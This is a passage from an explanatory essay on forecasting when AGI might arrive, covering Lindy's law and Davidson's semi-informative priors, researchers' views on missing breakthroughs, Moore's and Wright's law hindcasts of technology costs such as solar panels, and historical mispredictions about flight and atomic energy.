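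AGI may also need more than one such advance. If the unknown rate is the same for each, the chance of *k* advances within *x* years is (*x*/(*x* + *T*))^*k*. For two advances as large as the transformer, the chance is 6 per cent within three years and reaches 50 per cent after almost 22 years. Alexander's figures are for a single advance, so they are too high for anyone who thinks AGI needs several.

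Alexander did answer the objection that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the next paradigm should be harder to find. He replied that fields usually gain researchers as problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. However, the gaps in his own list aren't constant. The multi-layer network and modern deep learning were 43 years apart, and the later gaps were seven, five and two years. Progress may have sped up, or he may have counted smaller advances as he got closer to the present.

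The other objection is that a new idea needs years of development. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building larger models and could now give a promising new method enormous compute immediately. This is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips, but less so for one that needs different hardware or kinds of data nobody has collected.

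He added that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If improvement stalls, he expects them to try existing alternatives and find a working one within months. But this weakens his first argument, because if researchers had little reason to replace the transformer, the nine years since 2017 are poor evidence of how long a serious search would take.

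A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* questioned the assumption that the question is asked at a random moment. Far more people ask about AGI today than in 1960. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling, so a typical person who asks should expect AGI within about one doubling time. At 11 per cent growth a year, that is less than seven years, whereas Lindy's law gives 70 if counted from the start of AI research in 1956. The reasoning is valid if the person asking is a random draw from everyone who will ever ask. But people could have made the same argument during any earlier boom in AI research, and they would have been wrong.

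### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, developed a method similar to Lindy's law but more careful. Davidson imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how many researchers and how much compute the field was using, and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, which is a stricter definition than being able to do most economically valuable work.

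He started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After *N* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(*N* + 2). By the end of 2020 AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gave a one in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036.

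In 1956 the rule would have implied implausibly high chances of AGI, 50 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. Davidson replaced the 2 with a number *m*, so that after *N* years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next year is 1/(*N* + *m*). The chance in the first year is then 1/*m*. Setting *m* to 100 gives a 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and setting it to 300, his preferred value, gives 4 per cent.

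Adding up the yearly chances shows how close this is to Lindy's law. The chance of success within the next *x* years works out as

*x*/(*x* + *N* + *m* − 1)

which is Lindy's formula with *m* − 1 years added to the time already spent. In effect, Davidson assumed that the field had failed for 299 more years than it really had. The extra years stand for what people know about other hard projects. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his own summary of the work, explains why something has to stand for it. A building that went up a month ago will probably last much longer than another month, because people know how long buildings usually stand. Lindy's law makes sense only for someone with no such knowledge.

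To choose *m*, Davidson compared AGI with several kinds of project. Scientists have often reached very ambitious goals within decades. For example, they did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but had built an atomic bomb by 1945. He concluded that a serious field should have at least a 5 per cent chance of success in its first 50 years, which puts *m* at no more than about 1,000. Inventions that transform all of society are much rarer, and he counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. After allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he took this rarity as a reason to keep *m* at 100 or above. He acknowledged how subjective these judgements are.

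Davidson then adjusted for growth in research by counting each 4 per cent of growth as one trial, because the number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research was growing by about 11 per cent a year, or nearly three trials, which raised his estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent. Counting trials by growth in compute raised it to 15 per cent. His overall estimate, which includes a 10 per cent initial weight on AGI being impossible, was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

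Davidson also tried models in which researchers must reach several goals, either in any order or one after another. These lowered the chance of success in the first decades but made little difference after 2020. The models don't assume any particular number of goals are left, and after 64 years there might be only one. Someone who is confident that several large discoveries are still missing should therefore estimate a much lower chance than Davidson does.

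A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated LessWrong guide to the method, accepted the yearly trials but called the chance of success on a "first trial" useless because AI research had no clear-cut first trial. Davidson can partly answer this, since dividing the years into months and lowering the first-trial chance to match would hardly change his results. But he still has no way to measure that chance, which affects his results more than anything else. His estimate for 2036 varies sixfold across his preferred range for *m*.

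A larger weakness is that Davidson excluded evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After AI's recent successes in mathematics, a forecaster who adds that evidence today may well raise them instead. His figures are best read as a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at AI itself.

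### What may still be missing

Estimates of *k* come mostly from researchers' views about what current systems cannot do. Alexander compares the possibilities to a family tree and asks how far back AGI and today's language models would share an ancestor. He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. By his account, LeCun would keep deep learning but replace language models, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, thinks AGI will combine deep learning ideas with something else.

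LeCun has since left Meta to work on his alternative. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he is building "world models" at his own company, AMI. These are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, so that a system can predict the effects of its actions. In Seoul in October he said the next breakthrough would come from such systems. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he argued that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

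That concession matters for predicting when AGI will arrive. Programming and mathematics are mental work, as is much of what people do in offices. A system could in principle do most economically valuable mental work without being able to learn to drive in an afternoon. So even if LeCun is right that language models will never understand the physical world as people do, AGI in the economic sense could still arrive without the breakthrough he thinks is needed. To rule that out, he would have to show that ordinary office work also depends on that understanding.

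Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap is in how models learn. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do, and that after several years of scaling the field was returning to an age of research. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human was five to twenty years away. The arrival-rate model gives a range about that wide if a handful of discoveries are missing.

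Hassabis names similar gaps but expects researchers to close them sooner. In a June 2026 interview, reported in the Chinese outlet 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he said that giving a model more text to work from at once would not produce long-term intelligence. AI agents would also need to store memories, consolidate them and avoid forgetting, and the next hurdle was to ask new questions. On 3 December, having just moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind, he told an audience at MIT that AGI might be only a few years off. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, he thinks models still lack consistency, since they make mistakes on basic questions, and originality, since they cannot come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis.

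His predicted dates for AGI changed faster than his list of gaps. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October, the calendar date at the middle of his range had moved more than a year earlier. Researchers may have made real progress on the gaps in that time, but he has not said publicly which of his one or two breakthroughs they have found.

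The disagreement over memory shows how hard it is to agree on the number of breakthroughs AGI needs. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model does not keep learning from its work as an employee would. Some researchers would count at least one missing breakthrough, because they think a system trained to imitate text cannot become one that keeps learning without a new kind of learning algorithm. Others would count none, because they think the obstacle is mainly cost. They think a company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let each customer's copy learn separately, but could solve the problem if it became worthwhile.

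Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a single large discovery. He doubts that language models will become AGI, and thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He argues that the genome is too small to hold a complicated design, and that one brain design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He agrees that a new approach takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to AGI. But several approaches have been in development for years without attracting attention, and he guesses that AGI would follow within two years of one becoming obviously impressive.

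On this view, trends in language models would give no warning, and the date would be as uncertain as the first row of the table of waits. Critics reply that a much better method would probably have shown up earlier in weaker forms, since many companies would profit from finding it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden jumps are rare, but points to ideas that people could have had long before they did, such as wheels on suitcases. Another objection is that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without success. The best answer to that may be the falling price of compute. By one rough estimate from 2025, a training run with as much calculation as a person's brain performs while they grow up cost about $200,000, and the price could fall to $30,000 within five years. Many more groups could then afford to test an unusual idea at full size. Even the person who made this argument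 thought it alone could not justify more than about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years.

Many people at AI companies think that present methods are enough, and OpenAI's Brockman believes they have already produced AGI. Their main evidence is that language models have kept improving as developers trained them with more compute. But the methods have changed a good deal since 2020, when developers relied on pretraining. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers can be checked and let them reason at length before responding. Someone who said in 2021 that language models needed a breakthrough to reach AGI can count these changes as the breakthrough, while someone who disagreed can call them an improvement to existing methods. Nobody can tell which of them was right unless both say in advance which abilities they expect present methods never to produce.

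If AGI needs no further breakthroughs, *k* is zero, and the arrival date depends on how steadily existing methods improve and how much more they need to improve.

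## Statistics on how technologies have improved

Records of how steadily AI methods improve cover only a few years, but many older technologies have decades of price data. Researchers have used this data to measure how well a technology's past rate of improvement predicts its later rate, even when nobody could have foreseen the inventions behind the later improvement.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

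Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year. If a unit costs *p* today, its cost after *t* years is

*p* × e^(*μt*)

where *μ*, the drift, is the yearly rate of change and is negative when costs fall. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

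Theodore Wright found a different pattern in a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If *Q* is cumulative production, cost is proportional to *Q*^(−*w*), so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). For solar panels, one estimate of *w* is 0.38, so the price falls by 23 per cent per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

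Moore's law and Wright's law differ on what drives progress. If every solar factory closed for ten years, Moore's law would predict much cheaper panels when the factories reopened, while Wright's law would predict no change in price.

### Testing Moore's law on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the broad version of Moore's law. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals. They used whatever data they could find, then dropped the 13 technologies whose data did not show a statistically significant fall in cost, which left 53.

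Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

where *n* is a random surprise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. The surprises are permanent. Suppose that a shortage of raw materials raises a price by 20 per cent. A forecaster who has drawn a straight line through the past data expects the price to return to the line. In the random walk, the forecaster starts again from the new price and expects it to fall at the old rate from there.

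Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts. For each technology, they started from a past year, estimated *μ* and *K* from the five yearly changes up to that year, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They then repeated this from each following year. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

If the model is right, the average squared error of a forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* years of data is

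*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future surprises. Each year adds an independent surprise with a variance of *K*², and these variances add up, so *τ* years contribute *K*² × *τ*. More data cannot reduce this term, because the surprises have not happened yet.

The second term comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging *m* noisy yearly changes, and this average has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The same estimate is applied to each of the *τ* future years, so its error is multiplied by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, most of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the drift.

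The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same data. This multiplies the average squared error, measured relative to the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of years of data. With 33 years of data the increase is only about 7%, but with five the error doubles.

### A ten-year forecast of solar prices

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The median forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or about $0.30 in 2013 dollars.

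For the uncertainty, *τ* is 10 and *m* is 33, so *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.15 × √13, or 0.54 on the logarithmic scale. A range of 1.96 standard deviations either side should contain the true price about 95 per cent of the time, and here it means dividing and multiplying the median by 2.9. With only five years of data the term rises to 10 + 100/5, or 30, and the factor to 5:

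| Years of data | *τ* + *τ*²/*m* | Standard deviation | 95 per cent range for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.47 | $0.12 to $0.76 |
| 33 | 13 | 0.54 | $0.10 to $0.87 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.82 | $0.06 to $1.51 |

The table treats *K* as known, so the last range is too narrow for someone who had only five years of data. Even so, it includes a near doubling of prices. A forecaster with 33 years of data could be fairly confident that panels would get cheaper, but could not tell whether they would cost 15 cents or 60.

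### How well the hindcasts fitted

As the formula predicts, the errors grew with the forecast horizon and shrank when Farmer and Lafond used longer windows of up to 16 years. Randomly removing half of the technologies did not change the pattern. Some of the records contain clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Farmer and Lafond concluded that surprises are correlated, so an unusually bad year tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this, and a value of 0.63 reproduced the errors well at almost all horizons. They chose that value to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit. Estimating the parameter from the individual price records gave only about 0.25, which fitted the errors poorly. With a value of 0.63, the 95 per cent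 range for solar in 2023 widens to between $0.07 and $1.26.

Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this. Other tests have found that progress was faster than forecast. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, against costs in 2019. Moore's and Wright's laws did better than panels of experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. The comparison included only energy technologies and, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes, covered at most ten years, so it doesn't show that forecasts are generally too pessimistic.

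Transistor counts have been easier to forecast. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to chips made between 1970 and 2014, and all the data from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals.

*The real cost of sequencing* explains long exponential trends in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each new technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches its limits, by which time another technique has begun to improve. A forecaster who extrapolates the overall trend assumes that somebody will find the next technique before the current one levels off.

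This assumption worked well enough for 53 technologies to give forecasts whose errors could be measured. This is direct evidence against the claim that predicting a rate of progress requires knowing the discoveries behind it.

### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on annual production, and two combinations of these laws. They fitted each law to the data before a given year and scored its forecasts for later years.

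Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between the laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so choosing a predictable technology would improve a forecast more than choosing the right law. A combination of the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Its extra parameter had allowed it to fit random variation in the data.

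The economist Devendra Sahal had already worked out why Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *r*, it doubles at regular intervals, so a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. The logarithm of cost then has a yearly drift of −*w* × *r*, where *w* is the exponent in Wright's law. For solar panels, *w* is 0.380 and *r* is 0.318, which gives a drift of −0.121. The drift measured directly from the same prices is also −0.121.

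Those solar figures come from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, who repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using Farmer and Lafond's methods. They gave the Wright's law forecasts the true production figures for future years, an advantage a real forecaster would not have. Those forecasts were still only slightly better, because cumulative production grows so smoothly that knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

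As a result, these data can't show whether producing more of a technology makes it cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and production is well established but the causal relationship is not. Lower prices also raise sales, so causation may run the other way. The direction of causation matters little while production keeps growing at its usual rate, but it matters a great deal if somebody tries to change that rate. For example, a government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is assuming that the relationship in Wright's law is causal.

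Forecasts of AI have the same weakness, because computing power, investment and model performance have all grown together. Extrapolating performance over time can therefore look accurate without showing what would happen if investment stopped growing.

### How the solar forecasts have fared

More than a decade of solar prices can now be compared with the forecasts. Extending Farmer and Lafond's calculation to 2025 gives a median of $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars. The 95 per cent range is $0.05 to $1.23 if surprises are correlated and about $0.075 to $0.81 if they are not. According to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, panels cost about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, or between $0.06 and $0.07 in 2013 dollars.

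Prices therefore fell to about a quarter of the median forecast. They ended up inside the wider range and just outside the narrower one, so the forecast held only with the correction for correlated surprises. Farmer and Lafond had also given a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which now looks very unlikely.

Some of the fall in solar panel prices reflects a glut. *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late December 2023 analysts thought mainstream panels were selling below their manufacturing cost, though some of the most competitive companies received higher average prices and new factories may have lower costs than analysts assumed. Two years later, factories worldwide could make about 1,635 gigawatts of panels a year, but only 697 gigawatts were installed in 2025, according to *Snapshot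 of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026). Many production lines were old and probably uncompetitive, but usable capacity was still far above demand.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on which country's prices are used. NREL, a US national laboratory, put the average American price at $0.29 in the third quarter of 2024, nearly three times the world spot price. In 2013 dollars that is about $0.22, arguably close to the median forecast of $0.27 for that year.

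Lafond and colleagues assumed for their forecast that cumulative production would keep growing by about 37 per cent a year (a logarithmic rate of 32 per cent). According to Jäger-Waldau, production grew by 29.6 per cent a year between 2014 and 2025. Under Wright's law, this slower growth should have made the fall in price smaller than forecast, but the fall was larger, so the learning rate must have risen. Masson and colleagues put the rate at 20 per cent until the world had about 2 gigawatts of solar capacity. Prices then stalled during a silicon shortage, and the learning rate has been 40 per cent since capacity reached about 10 gigawatts. The industry's roadmap, ITRPV (2026), gives an average of 26 per cent for 1976 to 2025, which hides these changes.

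Learning rates have changed for other technologies too. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost of launching cargo into orbit followed Wright's law almost perfectly, but with a higher learning rate since about 2010. Extrapolating from the earlier decades would have overestimated later launch costs.

Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity. For household systems, they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (error range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11). Interpolating gives about 3.5 cents for 2025, or 2.3 cents for large plants, whose electricity they estimated cost about two-thirds as much. The actual world average was 4.4 cents, slightly more than the year before, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Inflation explains part of the gap, and the result is well within the error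 range. Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the International Renewable Energy Agency, expect smaller cost declines up to 2035 than in the past.

Solar electricity ended up more expensive than expected even though panels ended up cheaper. Panels make up only 20 to 35 per cent of the price of the cheapest large solar plants, and the costs of land, labour, wiring and loans do not follow the same trend, so a forecaster could have predicted panel prices perfectly and still been wrong about the price of electricity.

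### When an industry aims for the forecast

Moore's law was partly a target. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that the chip industry used it to plan research and development. A company designing a chip for sale in two years has to assume what factories will be able to make by then, and the factories' suppliers have to assume what equipment will be needed. If they all expect the same doubling, each has a reason to deliver its part on time. A company that falls behind will lose customers, while one that gets too far ahead may find that its suppliers are not ready. Expecting the doubling therefore helped make it happen, though chip companies also needed more and more researchers to keep up.

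Solar manufacturers have a similar arrangement in the ITRPV roadmap, which treats the learning rate as something the industry has to work to maintain. Some of the steadiness of the trends in the hindcasts may therefore come from companies that knew the trend and spent whatever they needed to stay on it. Such a trend can end when the next step costs more than it is worth, and past prices may give no warning.

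However, targets can't explain all of the regularity. The costs of polystyrene and vinyl chloride also fell, and their makers had no famous law to use as a target. Confidently forecasting a cost also isn't enough to achieve it. For several decades, experts predicted that American nuclear power would cost about a third of what it actually did, and the industry had strong reasons to want those predictions to come true.

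Forecasts of AGI can attract money, but they are less useful for coordinating work than Moore's law was. Engineers could use Moore's law to work out how many transistors to fit on a chip and by when, so they knew every year whether they were on schedule. They can't work out from a forecast of AGI in 2029 what to build in 2027. Forecasts of computing power are more like Moore's law, because chipmakers, power companies and AI developers can plan around a specific amount. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends among the inputs to AGI forecasts that carry real predictive information, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware.

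### From prices to AGI

Farmer and Lafond's sample leaves out the technologies that didn't improve. They excluded nuclear power, whose cost had generally risen by a factor of two or three, along with crude oil, petrol and maize. They made this selection using the whole record, which a forecaster at the beginning would not have had. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956 and solar cells first powered a satellite in 1958, and nothing in the price records of the time would have shown that solar cells, rather than nuclear power, would become 2,000 times cheaper. Inventions that never worked don't appear in the sample because nobody sold them. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own dataset, taken from published examples, probably has a strong sample bias.

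This selection matters less for AI than for an untried technology, since AI has already been improving for years and would have passed the test for inclusion. But it still removes cases in which early progress stopped and costs rose again, and a sceptic about AGI would most like to estimate how likely that is.

A more serious difficulty is that the studies are about cost, and extrapolating a cost does not require predicting a new ability. A solar panel in 1958 already turned sunlight into electricity, and later panels did the same for less money. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that even costs are hard to compare when a product changes, as televisions did. AGI would be a new product, with no past price to extrapolate. The price of a calculation does have a long record, and the evidence supports forecasting it, but calculation is only one of several inputs to AGI, and the others may not improve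 as quickly.

If somebody found a measure of AI ability that behaved like these prices, though, the hindcasts would suggest how precisely a date could be forecast. Dividing the forecast error by the drift converts it into years. With 33 years of data on solar panels, a one-standard-deviation error in the ten-year forecast equals 0.54/0.10, or more than five years of progress. Transistor costs fell about five times as fast, while their yearly surprises were only about 60 per cent larger, so the same calculation gives less than two years.

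AI's rapid progress does not guarantee that it would be as predictable as progress in transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger surprises, with *K* typically about three-quarters of the yearly drift. At that ratio, a ten-year forecast from five years of data would have a standard deviation of about four years, or more than five if surprises are correlated. If the median forecast date were 2036, both 2031 and 2041 would be quite ordinary outcomes.

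These figures are for a forecaster who knows exactly which level to wait for. Farmer and Lafond worked through such a case, in which a rival source of energy cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and stayed at that price on average. If the price of panels fell by 10 per cent a year, they would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. Farmer and Lafond could calculate this because they already knew the rival's price, in the same units as the price of panels.

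Nobody has a comparable figure for the level AGI would require. An error in that figure matters less the faster the measure improves. At the rate solar prices have fallen, misjudging the required level by a factor of three shifts the date by 11 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, misjudging the required amount by a factor of 1,000 would shift the date by only three years. This is the best reason to think that a rough estimate of the level could still give a useful date. But it applies only if some amount of effective compute would be enough for AGI, and the price records of other technologies cannot establish that.

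## Histories of discovery and studies of research effort

AGI would be a first, so it may be closer to other firsts, such as the aeroplane and the release of atomic energy, than to price records. People who doubt forecasts often cite these two because leading experts misjudged both shortly before they happened.

### Wilbur Wright on flight

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a new glider on the coast of North Carolina. It produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and when Wilbur tried to turn, the nose sometimes swung the other way. They had broken the distance record for gliding but still considered the experiments a failure. Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted at the time that people would fly someday, but it would "not be within our lifetime".

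*Not within a Thousand Years* quotes that passage and notes that Orville later remembered the prediction as a thousand years. *Great Aviation Quotes* gives a third version, from a November 1908 speech in which Wilbur told the Aéro Club de France that he had said fifty years. All three were badly wrong, since the brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Ten weeks before that flight, a New York Times editorial put flying machines one million to ten million years away.

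Wilbur knew as much about flying as almost anyone alive, but he misjudged the obstacle. The brothers had designed the glider using other people's lift figures, which did not fit their wings. Over the following months they measured lift themselves in a small wind tunnel, which resolved much of the difficulty. In August 1901 Wilbur could not tell whether the problem was bad lift figures or a deep gap in science. AI researchers are in a similar position when a method falls short and they don't know why.

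Wilbur added in the Paris speech that the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since, but he had defended another prediction only ten months earlier. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908 to an engineer who had advised the brothers, he maintained that anybody else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He pointed out that two years had passed since French rivals promised to surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. French designers had borrowed from accounts of the Wrights' gliders, so their solution may not count as independent, but Wilbur still seems to have overestimated the difficulty both before and after he solved the problem.

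### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Newspapers around the world reported the remark. Two days later, New Zealand's Otago Daily Times printed a short cable, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the heading "A theory exploded".

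How wrong Rutherford was depends on which version of his remark is accurate. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the account in The Times, where he was discussing atoms bombarded with protons from an accelerator. That method uses more energy than it releases, so he was right about it. Another version limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal". But a 1939 biography quotes him as saying that people could not control atomic energy commercially and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". The first two versions cover only methods known at the time, while the third is also a forecast about whatever physicists would learn later, and it was wrong within a decade.

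Rutherford may not have believed his own public remark playing down atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin, as summarised by Backreaction, thinks he made it deliberately because he feared a new weapon. In *Lab Lib*, published in the London Review of Books, the biologist Max Perutz says a later biography demolished the myth that Rutherford failed to foresee practical uses. If so, the remark is poor evidence of what experts could foresee.

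Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. While crossing a street, he thought of a way around the problem. If there were an element whose atoms each split when struck by one neutron and released two, those two neutrons could split two more atoms, which would release enough neutrons to split four, and so on. After 80 rounds the reaction would have split about 10^24 atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech, though Szilard later could not remember the month.

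Leo Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, because the published masses of atoms implied that it could break apart and release energy, but the published mass of helium was wrong. The patent he applied for in 1934 described alternating reactions in carbon and beryllium that would not have worked either. When chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, Szilard already knew why it mattered, but others were slower to see it. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for a book on the dangers of AI, the physicist Enrico Fermi first dismissed a chain reaction with "Nuts!", then called it a remote possibility, and when a colleague pressed him, said he meant 10 per cent. Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

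Szilard foresaw part of a discovery five years ahead by describing the property an element would need to have. MacIntyre's story of the wheel seems to rule out this kind of foresight. But Szilard could not predict when the discovery would come, because in 1934 that depended on whether any element had the property, and he had no evidence that one did.

### How such stories survive

People remember Wilbur's prediction because it failed so quickly. They rarely repeat the predictions of sceptics who were right or optimists who were wrong. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years, and there are still no commercial fusion power plants. People also remember lucky guesses. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, and physicists discovered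 it within weeks of the end of that year. Wells had no method that could have produced the date, and the atomic war he set in 1956 didn't happen.

Such stories can show that an expert's "never" or "not for fifty years" is weak evidence, but not how often experts are wrong or whether they tend to be too pessimistic, because nobody has counted the forecasts that people forgot. Researchers need to choose cases more systematically to learn how often technology surprises people.

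### A search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps in a measure of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, or 38 by the project's final count. The group measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

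AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how many years ahead of the earlier trend a jump in progress was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and only five have passed, so the invention was 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers treated each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure from it surprising.

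Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. These are the ten, with sizes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015):

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
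| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
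| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these needed no new idea. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel decided to build it that large, and it lost money for years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth having. A forecaster would have had to predict what somebody wanted, which is a different problem from predicting a discovery.

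The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. British warships had been growing in size at an increasing rate, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### Jumps that gave a warning

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. A plot of only the record crossing speeds would show decades of slow improvement followed by a sudden jump.

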